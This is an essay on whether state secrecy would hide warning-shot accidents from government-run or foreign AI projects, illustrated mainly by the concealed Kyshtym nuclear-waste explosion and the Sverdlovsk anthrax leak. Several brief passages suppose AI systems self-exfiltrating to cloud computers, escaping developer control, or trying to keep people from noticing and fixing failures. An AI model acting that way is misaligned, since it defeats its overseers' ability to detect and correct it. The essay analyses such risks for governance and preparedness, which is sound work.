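# State secrecy and concealed accidents: would warnings surface from government-run or foreign AI projects?

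## What a concealed accident is, and why it matters for AI

A concealed accident is one that the responsible government knows about and hides, denies or misdescribes. The best-known examples come from nuclear and biological work in the Soviet Union: the 1957 explosion at a plutonium plant near the town of Kyshtym, the 1979 escape of anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, and the first days after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986. The early COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan is usually grouped with these cases. Officials there hid the outbreak, but whether an accident started it is still disputed. Democracies, including the United States and Britain, have also concealed accidents.

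An accident's exposure lag is the time between the accident and reliable public knowledge of it. The lag was days for Chernobyl and decades for some other accidents. An official admission, in which the responsible government publicly acknowledges the accident, often comes even later.

All this matters for artificial intelligence because a good deal of thinking about AI safety leans on accidents becoming public.

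### The hope for a warning shot

Many people who fear a catastrophe from advanced AI expect a warning shot first. A warning shot is an accident or near miss, short of catastrophe, that shows a danger clearly enough to change what people do. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't, either because somebody stopped it or by luck. For example, engineers might catch an AI system copying itself out of its developer's computers. Arguments about future AI are abstract and have not persuaded most governments to do much, but an event might. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the Indian broadcaster NDTV in 2026 that only a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl could jolt world leaders into acting.

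The history of nuclear power gives this hope some support. In the early 1970s more than half of Americans supported building more nuclear plants, according to Just Security's *The United States Must Avoid AI’s Chernobyl Moment* (2025). By 1984, five years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, nearly two-thirds opposed it. The same article cites a statistical analysis that links Three Mile Island to a 72 percent decline in reactor construction worldwide, and reports that after Chernobyl countries were over 90 percent less likely to build nuclear plants than before. These are associations, and reactor builders also had trouble with costs in those years, but the accidents very likely had some effect.

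They could affect public opinion because people knew about them. Kyshtym had no comparable effect abroad, since hardly anybody there had heard of it.

Just Security published those figures as a caution to the AI industry, which could lose public support in the same way. But if a single accident can end a program, whoever runs the program has a strong reason to keep the accident quiet, and the more reliably accidents produce a backlash, the stronger that reason gets. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an essay from AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, predicts that the leaders of an AGI project would have this incentive because they would fear public backlash, faster rivals and being shut down. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, which the essay defines as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task.) The essay cites as a precedent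 the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb, whose leaders hid it from Congress partly for fear of losing their funding.

### Five steps from accident to public warning

For an accident inside a state project to warn the world, five things have to happen:

1. Someone on site notices.
2. The report travels upward, to people with the authority to stop the work or to tell others.
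3. The knowledge leaves the state, through disclosure, a leak or foreign detection (discovery by another country's instruments or intelligence services).
4. Outsiders believe it.
5. Someone acts.

These steps don't always happen in order. For example, foreign instruments can detect a radiation release before the country's own government hears of it. But a failure at any step can delay or stop the warning, so the question for each of the following cases is which step failed. Reformers who misidentify that step will fix the wrong problem. A law protecting whistleblowers, for instance, does not help when nobody noticed the accident.

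Explosions are easy to notice, but with AI, noticing an accident may be the hardest part. The AI Futures Project distinguishes failures in which an AI system tries to stop people from noticing and fixing the problem from failures in which it does not. Reactor accidents have all been of the second kind. Even those failures need somebody whose job is to look for them. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) suggests imagining that an unreleased frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) has copied itself to rented cloud computers, then asking who would detect it today, which agency would be responsible, and what legal powers that agency would need to stop the model. The exercise is useful because a government can do it now, before anything has escaped.

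If someone does notice a problem, they need a way to report it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a set of proposals for a government-led effort, puts "information escalation" first among its safety features. Staff would have to report at regular intervals, whenever the computing power used in training crossed a threshold, and whenever a worrying capability appeared. They would also have emergency protocols, formal ways to dissent and stronger whistleblower protection. These measures are sensible, but they only get reports to the project's leaders, and there may be very few of them. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, a few dozen people work out whether the latest systems are trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials reads their reports and decides which worries to dismiss. Something like this happened in the Manhattan Project, where some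 physicists worried that the first test would ignite the atmosphere. Their colleagues did the calculations, argued for a while and concluded that the test was safe. They were right, but nobody outside the project could check. The essay predicts arguments with similar stakes in an AGI project, "only with fewer calculations and more speculation."

The Manhattan Project also shows that a secret can leak to a rival state without reaching the public. The project pioneered compartmentalization, which divides work so that each worker knows only a part. It still led to over 1,500 investigations of unauthorized disclosures, as the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) reports from the project's declassified official history. The AI Futures Project points out that the bomb builders kept their work from Congress but failed to keep it from the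 Soviet Union, so Stalin knew more about it than American legislators did. A rival's intelligence service that learns of an accident may have reasons of its own to say nothing, so foreign detection helps the public only if the foreign government discloses what it finds.

Even when a warning surfaces, people may not believe it, especially if it concerns a near miss, because the disaster did not happen. One engineer may see a narrow escape where another sees a bug that the team has since fixed. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, notes that people interpret the evidence for AI risks differently, and leaves open which events would count as warning shots for which decision makers. Secrecy also makes warnings harder to believe, because a source inside a secret project can describe what happened but usually cannot lawfully hand over the logs that would prove it.

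Someone must also act on a warning, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that anyone in a race would. The paper models the race to AGI as a game in which each player weighs the payoff from leading, L, against the payoff from following, F. A disaster reduces both players' payoffs by the same amount, D, whoever causes it, so D cancels out when a player is indifferent between leading and following (L = F). As long as the winner takes nearly everything, a warning shot can therefore convince everyone that a disaster would be worse than they had thought and still leave the pressure to move first roughly unchanged. A player who thinks its own odds of avoiding disaster are better than its rival's will even speed up. The paper allows an exception for an event severe enough to make players and regulators change the payoffs, for example by imposing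 liability.

How much weight this deserves depends on whether the real race looks like that. Companies building reactors in the 1970s were not competing for a single prize, and public accidents did change behavior in that industry. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that it is hard to predict whether such events will come, but that the world is not prepared to make full use of them if they do.

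### What classification does

Classification is the legal marking of information as secret, so that only people with a security clearance and a need to know may see it. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the basic rules in the United States. It defines three levels by the harm that officials could reasonably expect from a leak: Confidential for "damage" to national security, Secret for "serious damage" and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave damage".

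To see a classified document, a person needs a clearance (an official finding of eligibility), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know (a decision that the person requires that particular information for official work). A Top Secret clearance therefore does not give access to every Top Secret file, and even an engineer with every clearance may have no right to learn about an accident in the next building.

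An accident can also become secret without anyone deciding to hide it. Under the order, a person who summarizes classified material must carry its markings over to the new document, so an accident report that draws on secret design data is secret as soon as someone writes it. This copying, known as derivative classification, accounts for nearly all classification decisions. In 2017, the last year with a government-wide count, agencies reported 58,501 original decisions, which are new judgments that something should be secret, and 49 million derivative ones, over 800 times as many, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*.

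The White House order on classification bars officials from classifying information in order to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, or to spare an agency embarrassment. This ban has limited effect because it concerns motive, and an accident in a weapons program will often reveal something about the weapon, which gives officials a permitted reason to classify it. When there is an imminent threat to life, the order also allows an agency head to share secrets with people who lack clearance. But sharing is optional, the procedures must keep the number of recipients small, and the information stays classified afterward. An agency might use this provision to call a mayor, but not to warn the public.

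Declassification is the formal lifting of classification, by schedule, review or request. Whoever classifies a record sets an end date, normally no more than 25 years away. Records of permanent historical value are automatically declassified at 25 years unless an exemption applies, and exemptions can last until 50 or 75 years. In practice, declassification takes longer. The Knight First Amendment Institute blames much of the delay on the National Archives' lack of authority to release other agencies' records. The Archives must send each file back to the agency that wrote it, which may pass parts on to several more. In September 2026, almost 25 years after the 9/11 attacks, the federal Public Interest Declassification Board was still pressing agencies to review two sets of records from the 9/11 Commission, according to its *Declassifying High-Priority 9/11 Records* (2026). This timetable may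 be acceptable for historical research, but it is too slow for warnings about AI if AGI is trained before 2030, which the AI Futures Project thinks there is a good chance of.

### Hiding, misdescribing and not knowing

A government may say nothing about an accident because it doesn't know about it. Perhaps nobody at the site noticed, or those who noticed told no one above them. By the definition at the start, an accident the government doesn't know about is not a concealed one, though outsiders can't tell the two apart.

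A government can also misdescribe an accident, admitting that something happened but giving a false account of its cause or scale, as Soviet officials did when they blamed the anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk on bad meat. A false account can be harder to overcome than silence, because outsiders who already have an explanation see less reason to look for another, and skeptics have to disprove the official explanation before anyone listens to their own.

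Real cases mix these. A government is made up of many offices, and a plant director who doesn't tell the ministry about an accident is hiding it from the state as well as from the public. The ministry may then sincerely deny that it happened. So an investigation has to find out who knew, when, and whom they told, not just that "the state" concealed an accident.

### The argument from precedent

The worry about AI can be written as a short argument:

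1. States have hidden serious accidents in their secret programs, some for decades.
2. A government-run AI project, or a foreign one, would be secret in similar ways.
3. So warnings from inside such a project may not surface, or may surface too late to matter.

*China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023), published in Foreign Affairs by Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley of the Center for a New American Security, made an early version of this argument about China. It began with Chernobyl, an obscure power station where a flawed design and operators' mistakes caused the worst nuclear catastrophe of the Cold War while the superpowers were watching each other's missiles. Authoritarian mishandling made the disaster worse. In Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley added that Chinese authorities had harassed, detained and discredited people who raised the alarm over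 HIV-contaminated blood in the 1990s, SARS in 2002 and the outbreak in Wuhan. Drexel proposed that other countries find ways to monitor dangerous work in Chinese AI labs, which would mean relying on foreign detection.

The AI Futures Project applies much the same reasoning to the United States. The country has no AGI project under direct state control, but some plans would centralize Western AGI development in one project, as Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) notes. Part of the government's work on AI is already secret. In a June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the White House told agencies to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for assessing advanced cyber capabilities.

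A critic can attack the argument in two places, the first being the selection of cases behind the first premise. Kyshtym and Sverdlovsk are famous because they were severe and became public. A list of such cover-ups cannot show how often states conceal accidents. It rarely includes accidents that a government promptly announced, which makes concealment look more common than it is, and it omits accidents that are still secret, which makes concealment look less common.

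The other is the second premise's comparison of AI to nuclear or biological work. Other countries can detect fallout that drifts across their borders, but a failure inside a data center produces nothing similar. On the other hand, an AI company has customers, unlike a weapons plant, and that could make its work harder to hide. The AI Futures Project expects that a company could keep AGI secret if it built it in the next few years, but concedes that this would be wrong if the training were inherently hard to conceal, as it might be for a system that learned from its conversations with millions of users.

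## Kyshtym, 1957: a nuclear-waste explosion that Moscow and the CIA both kept quiet

On 29 September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, a plant in the southern Urals that made plutonium for Soviet bombs. The plant belonged to a closed city code-named Chelyabinsk-40, so the accident is named after Kyshtym, the nearest ordinary town. The Soviet government did not admit the accident until 1989. The CIA heard about it within eight months but told the public nothing until 1977, when an American citizens' group asked for its files.

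### How the tank exploded

To make plutonium, a plant irradiates uranium in a reactor, dissolves it in acid and separates out the plutonium. This leaves a liquid full of fission products, the radioactive fragments of split uranium atoms. They give off heat as they decay, so the liquid needs cooling for years.

Mayak kept this waste in water-cooled metal tanks inside concrete vaults, each tank holding 70 to 80 tons. Akleyev and colleagues described the failure of tank 14 in a 2017 paper based on Soviet records, which the blog essay *Soviet nuclear disasters* quotes. In September 1957 the tank's temperature-control system failed and too little cooling water reached it. The waste heated until all its water had evaporated, leaving dry nitrate salts. Nitrates supply oxygen, which is why explosives often contain them. The salts reached 330 to 350 °C and exploded at 4:20 p.m. on 29 September.

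The explosion was chemical, with no nuclear chain reaction. James Mahaffey, whose book *Atomic Accidents* the same essay quotes, puts its force at up to 100 tons of TNT, enough to throw off the tank's 160-ton concrete lid. In his version, though, a cooling pipe broke in 1956, and the engineers turned off the water rather than dig up the tank, then forgot about it for a year. If so, people at the plant knew that the tank had no cooling, and the accident resulted more from poor judgment than from faulty instruments. Akleyev's team is probably more reliable, since Mahaffey believed that no records of the accident's effects existed.

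The tank held about 20 million curies of radioactivity (a curie is roughly the activity of one gram of radium). About 90 percent of it fell within five kilometers as coarse particles. The other two million curies rose in a plume that the wind carried north-northeast over about 23,000 square kilometers, an area the size of New Jersey.

### What the neighbors were told

About 270,000 people lived under the plume. Officials evacuated more than 20 villages, with over 11,000 inhabitants. People in the nearest villages left within about ten days, but the last evacuees waited almost two years. Peasants had to slaughter their livestock and bury their crops, and the authorities then demolished the houses.

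Nobody told them officially what had happened. The explosion had lit up the sky, and the regional press suggested that the northern lights had appeared unusually far south. A source who described this to the CIA in 1976 called it a flimsy attempt. That account is one of several in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request*, a file of CIA reports and official letters that the American nuclear regulator's staff put together in 1978. (FOIA lets anyone request US government records, subject to exemptions that include classified material.)

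Another report in the file, from March 1959, describes Kamensk-Uralsky, a city downwind. Shops there selling milk, meat and other food closed as a precaution against radiation. Two days later fresh supplies arrived by train and truck, and people queued at the vehicles as they had in the war. A few leading citizens angered everyone else by wearing small radiation counters that ordinary people couldn't get. So the residents knew there had been a nuclear accident, and many could guess where, but they had no account of what caused it or how much radiation they had received.

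In the late 1960s the Soviet government turned the most contaminated land into a nature reserve. This was a clever cover, because it gave guards a harmless-sounding reason to keep the public out while scientists studied the contamination.

### When did the CIA know?

The first rumors in the West appeared in newspapers, but nothing came of them. *An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster* (Soran and Stillman, 1982), a report from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, mentions a Copenhagen paper that wrote of a "catastrophic accident" in April 1958 and an Austrian paper that ran a similar story in 1959.

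The CIA's earliest released report is a cable of 23 May 1958. Soviet employees and visitors at the Brussels world's fair had been saying, "independently but consistently," that people all over the Soviet Union knew of an accidental atomic explosion. More reports followed over the next three years:

| Date of CIA report | When the accident supposedly happened | What the source described |
|---|---|---|
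| 23 May 1958 | Spring 1958 | An atomic explosion in Chelyabinsk province; several score dead in the usual version, many more according to rumor |
| 4 March 1959 | Winter 1957 | An unspecified accident at an atomic plant at Kasli, near Kyshtym; food shops closed |
| 5 August 1959 | Before June 1959 | Radioactive soil; the authorities resettled several communities |
| 16 February 1961 | March 1958 | An explosion that wrecked part of the nuclear plant at Kyshtym; villages burned down, and people allowed to take only the clothes they wore |
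| December 1961 (two reports) | April 1960 or May 1961 | A "terrific explosion"; red dust on the trees; hospital patients with peeling skin |

Some later accounts date the CIA's knowledge of the accident to 1958, and others hold that by 1960 informants and spy photographs had given it a clear picture. The released papers support the 1958 date, but they don't show that the agency had a clear picture. By 1961 it had identified the right province and plant and knew about the evacuations, but it had at least four dates for the accident and no agreed cause. The source of the February 1961 report could not tell whether the explosion was nuclear or chemical, and none of the released reports from those years mentions a waste tank.

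The CIA refused to release 15 documents that could change this judgment. Twelve of them date from December 1958 to April 1963. One of those, an April 1961 document from the agency's Office of Scientific Intelligence, may have been an attempt to make sense of the raw reports.

### An exile, a lawsuit threat and a flat denial

The story became widely known in November 1976, when Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet geneticist in exile in England, wrote about it in *New Scientist*. In an article mostly about Soviet dissidents, he mentioned that buried nuclear waste in the Urals had erupted like a volcano, contaminating probably more than a thousand square miles and killing hundreds of people.

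Support came quickly from Lev Tumerman, a Soviet scientist who had emigrated to Israel. Around 1960 he had driven through the area, where road signs warned against stopping for the next 20 or 30 kilometers, and had seen nothing but the chimneys of destroyed houses. When Soran and Stillman later wrote to him, Tumerman carefully separated what he had seen from what he had been told. Local people had told him of a major explosion at a military nuclear plant, but nobody knew what kind of explosion it was.

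American officials were slow to connect this with their own files. A CIA memorandum from December 1976 describes an unsuccessful search for a waste burial site near Blagoveshchensk, a town west of the Urals where officials thought Medvedev had placed the accident. In February 1977 an official at the federal energy agency wrote that the agency had only vague, "rumor-like" reports of an accident in the Urals.

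Richard Pollock of the Critical Mass Energy Project, a group critical of nuclear power, requested the CIA's records under FOIA. In November 1977 the agency sent him three press reports and 11 partly redacted documents of its own. NZPA's *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster*, a wire story from that month, reported that Pollock planned to go to court for the rest and that a CIA spokesman replied that the documents would "have to stand on their own two feet."

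The Soviet government had still not acknowledged the accident in 1978, when an American delegation visited to discuss nuclear safety. The delegation's members showed their hosts a *New York Times* article about it. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff, the Soviet officials answered each time that they knew nothing about the accident and dealt only with peaceful power plants. Some of them may have been telling the truth, since the Soviet state compartmentalized its weapons work and a power-plant official had no need to know about Mayak.

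### Working it out from deer and lake water

The best evidence came from Soviet ecologists, who studied the large area contaminated by the explosion and published their findings. They did not say where the land was or how it had become radioactive, and wrote as if somebody had contaminated it for an experiment. Medvedev noticed these papers and used them to argue his case at greater length.

Scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee then checked that case and found at least 115 relevant papers. Stanley Auerbach, an ecologist there, explained the method to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in May 1979, and *Another Perspective of the 1958 Soviet Nuclear Accident* (1979) is the transcript. The group reasoned roughly as follows.

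The contamination was too strong and too widespread to have come from an experiment. Some soil carried 3.4 millicuries of strontium-90 per square meter, close to the level at which radiation visibly harms living things. One study involved 21 contaminated deer, which need a large range, and the contaminated lakes covered up to 20 square kilometers.

Auerbach's group located the site by comparing the species and soil types in the papers with Soviet natural-history references. Only one region had that combination, and a single paper had inadvertently named Chelyabinsk province.

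The cause was harder to find, and the decisive evidence was chemical. Splitting uranium produces strontium-90 and cesium-137 in similar amounts, and they decay at similar rates, so a reactor accident or a bomb should leave about as much of each. The Soviet samples contained up to a hundred times as much strontium as cesium, so most of the cesium must have been removed before the release. The lake studies also showed plenty of cerium-144, which mostly disappears within a few years, so the material was only one or two years old when it escaped. Auerbach concluded that the most credible source was a store of fresh waste from plutonium production, and suggested that the Soviets might have extracted the cesium to make radiation sources for sterilizing food.

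Auerbach disputed some of Medvedev's claims. Medvedev had calculated that one lake contained a billion curies of strontium-90, which Auerbach thought was at least a thousand times too high. The figure must have been too high, since the whole tank held 20 million curies in total. At that point Auerbach was confident only that an area of more than 25 square kilometers was very highly contaminated. Trabalka, Eyman and Auerbach (1980) were more confident in *Analysis of the 1957-1958 Soviet Nuclear Accident*, published in *Science*, where they wrote that the evidence appeared to confirm an extensive contaminated zone and an accident with nuclear waste.

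### The doubters

Other American experts disagreed. Stratton and colleagues argued in *Science* in 1979 that a waste tank was most unlikely to explode, because the heat from a given quantity of fission products is predictable and engineers can build very reliable cooling. They suggested that the contamination was fallout from Soviet bomb tests on Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic island more than a thousand miles to the north. They also found it hard to believe that such a large area could be contaminated without more than one person discussing it in over 20 years.

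This last argument makes sense in an open society, but here it meant counting successful secrecy as evidence that there was nothing to hide. It was also out of date, because the CIA had by then released reports from several sources. The missing cesium was already evidence against bomb tests as the explanation.

Soran and Stillman made the most detailed case for the doubters. They agreed that the land was contaminated, but blamed years of careless operation:

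- The reactors discharged radioactive cooling water into the Techa, a small river with a tiny fraction of the flow of the Columbia, which served the American plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington.
- A chemical plant's smokestack produced acid rain and perhaps radioactive iodine, which could explain the dead vegetation.
- The Soviets may have put liquid waste in an open pond. When the pond dried out, wind could have spread the dust.

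On this view, the poisoned river could explain the empty villages without a disaster, since officials would have had to move people away from it anyway. Much of this was sound. Mayak had dumped waste into the Techa from 1949 to 1952, and villagers downstream developed radiation sickness. Soran and Stillman allowed that ammonium nitrate in the dried pond might have exploded, which is chemically close to what happened, but they rejected a waste accident as the main cause.

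Records that became available after the Soviet Union collapsed established that a waste tank had exploded. The plume contaminated some 8,900 square miles, including land with far fainter traces than those Auerbach was counting. The Oak Ridge group's deduction was remarkably accurate. According to Akleyev's team, the waste was about a year old, and the plant had indeed extracted its cesium.

Medvedev was right about the cause and the scale but probably wrong about the deaths. Akleyev and colleagues attribute about 27 of the 1,426 solid cancers in the exposed population to the accident, and they found no excess of leukemia deaths over 30 years. Those figures cover residents, so they are little help in estimating the harm to the workers and soldiers who cleaned up the site.

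The essay *Soviet nuclear disasters* says the doubters were wrong because they assumed that Soviet managers would use the safe designs Soviet engineers could produce. The US Department of Energy assumed the same. In January 1978 its under secretary, Dale Myers, wrote to Congress that the department had "no concrete information" on how the Soviets had handled waste in the late 1950s, but supposed they had handled it much as Americans did.

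Yet the US government had some information. Burr (2018), in *CIA Debriefed Soviet H-Bomb Eye-Witness in 1957*, describes a 1957 CIA report on German scientists who had worked at an institute about 20 miles from the Mayak complex. Mayak had sent them radioactive waste in one-liter steel canisters, some of which leaked, and the Germans saw no sign of protective measures. Either this report never reached the people who drafted Myers's letter or they drew no conclusions from it.

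### Was the CIA protecting the nuclear industry?

The CIA may have kept quiet about Kyshtym to spare the American nuclear industry, and Hanford in particular, from awkward questions, but the evidence for this is weaker than many accounts suggest. The motive is plausible because Hanford stored the same kind of waste in underground tanks, and Western governments had already been embarrassed that autumn by the reactor fire at Windscale in England.

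The CIA had reports from 1958 onward and did not publish them. Once the story was out, the Department of Energy played down the possibility that waste had exploded, which mattered for its own tanks. Myers told Congress that there was "no basis whatsoever" in the CIA reports for blaming waste, and that the department's experts could not conceive of a credible accident in which waste exploded. The first statement was arguably correct for the early reports, but a CIA report of March 1977 describes an explosion at a waste store, based on a traveler's story that closely matches Tumerman's. Four years later Los Alamos wrote its skeptical report at the department's request, and Soran and Stillman say openly that Medvedev's allegations bore on waste disposal in the United States.

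The idea that the CIA's earlier silence was meant to protect the nuclear industry is an inference. No legible passage in the released papers mentions that motive. The Energy Department's later behavior is weak evidence for it, because the department was a different agency acting two decades later, and it had a stake in waste disposal that the CIA didn't. Scientists at Oak Ridge, one of the department's own laboratories, also published the confirmation of the accident, so if there was a plan to suppress the story, nobody enforced it.

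In its 1977 letter to Pollock, the CIA justified its secrecy by citing properly classified material, the privacy of individuals and the director's legal duty to protect "intelligence sources and methods." An agency would cite these exemptions whatever its real motive, so they prove little. Still, the danger to sources was real. The people who talked in Brussels presumably went home to the Soviet Union, and publishing a report that only a few engineers could have supplied might have identified one of them. Burr found that the CIA still deleted all details of its informants when it declassified 1957 reports 60 years later, although US Army intelligence had released such details about one of its own informants.

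Photographs would have raised a similar problem, because Washington did not admit to flying over Soviet territory until Soviet missiles brought down an American U-2 spy plane near Sverdlovsk in May 1960. It is unclear from the released papers whether any photographs from such flights showed the damage at Mayak.

The CIA's silence may have been mostly routine, without anyone deciding to hide Kyshtym from the American public. The early reports were secondhand and contradictory, and intelligence agencies do not normally publish such things. The reports were classified from the start, and nobody had the job of asking whether the public should know. The strongest objection to this explanation is that the Cold War gave Washington good reason to embarrass Moscow with the accident, which makes it more likely that somebody considered publicizing it and saw a reason not to. That reason could have been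 protecting sources or avoiding trouble at Hanford, and the released documents do not show which.

### Why a rival may say nothing

Whichever motive was at work in 1958, governments have reasons to keep quiet about a rival's accident. A government that announces one may lose an informant, reveal a technique or be publicly humiliated if the report turns out to be wrong. Most of the benefit goes to other people, such as the villagers downwind or engineers who run similar plants elsewhere. Knowledge of a rival's weakness is also often more useful while the rival doesn't know you have it.

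A rival with similar technology has another reason for silence, because the news would raise questions about its own program. Using Kyshtym as anti-Soviet propaganda risked drawing attention to American nuclear sites, and the same problem would apply with some force to AI. If American intelligence announced that a Chinese model had escaped its developer's control, people would ask about American models built in much the same way. The evidence might also come from a hacked network or a recruited engineer, and the agency could lose that access by publishing enough detail to convince skeptics. A government that wanted stricter rules for everyone, or was losing the race, might still be glad to publicize the failure, but outsiders could not count on it.

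Such secrecy can also keep information from a government's own safety officials. In May 1978 a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to ask the staff for anything they could learn about the accident. A year later, as Auerbach began the briefing, another commissioner, John Ahearne, asked whether Auerbach had seen what the intelligence agencies held. Auerbach had used the papers released under FOIA, but said the wider question was difficult for him to address. Ahearne then asked whether access to that material would be useful to the Commission, and Auerbach replied that he could not judge that.

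## Sverdlovsk, 1979: an anthrax leak explained away as bad meat

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The American government had kept quiet about Kyshtym for two decades, but within a year of the Sverdlovsk outbreak it publicly blamed an accident at a germ-weapons laboratory. The accusation was correct, but many careful scientists doubted it, some of them until after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

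### A week of strange pneumonias

Sverdlovsk, now called Yekaterinburg, was an industrial city of 1.2 million people in the Urals. Compound 19, a closed military laboratory, stood near its southern end. *Epidemic of Mystery*, the opening chapter of David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009), describes three shifts of workers there growing anthrax bacteria in vats, drying them and grinding them into a fine powder. Anthrax is mainly a disease of grazing animals, and its bacteria form tough spores that can survive in soil for decades. People catch it through a cut in the skin, by eating infected meat or by breathing in spores. The skin form usually heals, but the other two are usually fatal without treatment.

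On Monday 2 April spores escaped from the compound into the air, and no document has settled why. The usual explanation comes from Ken Alibek, a defector and former deputy head of the Soviet germ-weapons program, who heard it secondhand. According to the newspaper Dawn's summary of his account, one shift removed a clogged air filter and left a note asking the next shift to replace it, but nobody did for several hours. A retired general gave the Russian press another version in 1991, in which somebody came in early and started work without turning on the filters.

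Two days later Yakov Klipnitzer, the chief doctor of a large hospital, called Margarita Ilyenko, who ran a smaller one, to ask whether her patients were dying. Two patients her hospital had referred had just died of what looked like severe pneumonia. By the night of 5 April patients were stumbling in the hallways, and some who had gone home after first aid were lying unconscious in the street. On 10 April Faina Abramova, a retired pathologist, performed an autopsy on a 37-year-old man who had been on reserve duty at an army base beside the laboratory. She found infected lymph nodes and lungs and a red ring of bleeding around the brain. After going through textbooks with her colleagues, she concluded that it was anthrax. Bacterial tests confirmed this by the next day.

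So the doctors needed a week to work out what the laboratory's staff could have told them at the start. The delay probably led to deaths. Later research put the most common incubation period at nine or ten days, so most of the people who had breathed in spores still felt well on 4 April, and antibiotics might have saved many of them. When medical teams did hand out preventive antibiotics, they gave them to the victims' households. That would make sense if families had shared bad meat, but it missed coworkers who might also have breathed in spores.

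### How officials built the meat story

On 12 April Vladimir Nikiforov, an infectious-disease specialist from Moscow, gathered the doctors and accepted Abramova's diagnosis. Pyotr Burgasov, the Soviet deputy minister of health, had worked at Compound 19 in the 1950s. He then declared that the source was contaminated meat from a village about nine miles away, and nobody in the room objected.

Viktor Romanenko, a public health researcher in Sverdlovsk, recalled in the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Soviet anthrax leak revisited as source of covid-19 sought* (2021) that the pattern and timing of the cases pointed to a single airborne release, and that he and his colleagues all thought the official account was nonsense. They still spent months seizing and testing meat. Police burned uninspected meat at checkpoints, and leaflets warned people not to buy meat from private sellers. Fire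 brigades also washed trees and the outsides of buildings, which made little sense if meat was the source.

In 1986, Burgasov, Nikiforov and two other Soviet physicians gave a full version of the official account to the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who recorded it in *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak* (Meselson, 1986). They said that a plant at Aramil, near the city, had made animal feed from slaughterhouse waste after a wet summer left farmers short of fodder. The plant failed to sterilize one 29-ton lot, which went on sale on 25 March. Animals sickened in eight villages, and their owners sold the meat at private markets. By the physicians' count, 96 people fell ill. Of these, 17 had skin infections and survived, while 79 had intestinal anthrax, and 64 of them died.

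The bad-meat story also explained facts that seemed not to fit it. Hardly any children fell ill, supposedly because families saved scarce meat for the adult who did the heaviest work and schools served only inspected meat. In 1980 a Soviet legal magazine reported that two people had been sentenced for selling meat from sick animals. Officials gave a nearly accurate death toll but lied about the cause.

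Meanwhile the KGB, the Soviet secret police, removed hospital and public health records that could have contradicted the official explanation. It also took autopsy reports, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). But nobody asked Ilyenko for her own notes, which she kept at home, and Abramova and her colleague Lev Grinberg kept autopsy notes and preserved tissue.

### The American accusation

The story reached the West through émigrés. In October 1979 a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt reported that a germ accident had killed thousands. In January 1980 *Posev*, a Russian magazine in the same city, gave the accident's place and month. Its anonymous source described an explosion at a military site, a cloud of bacteria and roughly a thousand dead.

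*U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) collects the declassified American documents. In an October 1979 report, the CIA put the deaths at 40 to 60 and found too little evidence to blame a weapons laboratory. As more reports came in, analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring of 1979. They found what looked like roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and signs that the Soviet defense minister had visited the city. The United States had collected evidence of the accident as it happened, but analysts didn't recognize it until émigrés told them where to look. A CIA memorandum from about 1980 called the case for a weapons accident circumstantial but "compelling."

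In March 1980 the American embassy in Moscow asked for an explanation of the outbreak. Leaks from the White House made the accusation public before the reply arrived. The Soviet government answered that the outbreak was natural, and its news agency published an article titled "A Germ of Lying," which accused Washington of trying to speed up the arms race. The Soviet army had invaded Afghanistan three months earlier, and relations were already bad.

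The leak mattered for more than the deaths it caused, because the Soviet Union and the United States had both signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which forbids countries to develop or produce germ weapons. Yet the United States never made the formal complaint that the treaty allows, as Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* points out.

### Why careful scientists doubted it

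Meselson had helped persuade President Nixon to give up American germ weapons. In 1980 the CIA asked him to help assess the evidence, but he didn't find it convincing.

His main difficulty was the timing of the cases. As he explained in Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*, anthrax appeared within about a week of exposure according to the textbooks, but people in Sverdlovsk had kept falling ill for six weeks. That seemed to fit bad meat, which people could refrigerate and eat later, better than a cloud of spores, which would have passed quickly. American analysts saw the same problem, so for a while their account included bad meat as well as the cloud. They supposed that the cloud had killed the first victims and that later ones had eaten animals infected by it.

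The Soviet account was also medically possible. Animals in the region often caught anthrax, and infected sausage had reportedly killed 27 people in the Russian city of Yaroslavl in 1927. Doctors cannot reliably tell the inhaled and intestinal forms apart by symptoms, and little research existed on the intestinal form.

The witnesses were weak. One important CIA source, a doctor who had been in Sverdlovsk before emigrating to Israel, had not treated any of the patients. On the other side, Donald Ellis, an American physicist who worked in the city from mid-April to mid-May 1979, noticed nothing unusual. His account was weaker evidence than it seemed, because he arrived after the worst days and fewer than a hundred deaths are easy to miss in a city that size. But it did count against *Posev*'s claim of a thousand deaths. Although *Posev* was right about the laboratory, its inflated death toll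 gave skeptics a valid objection.

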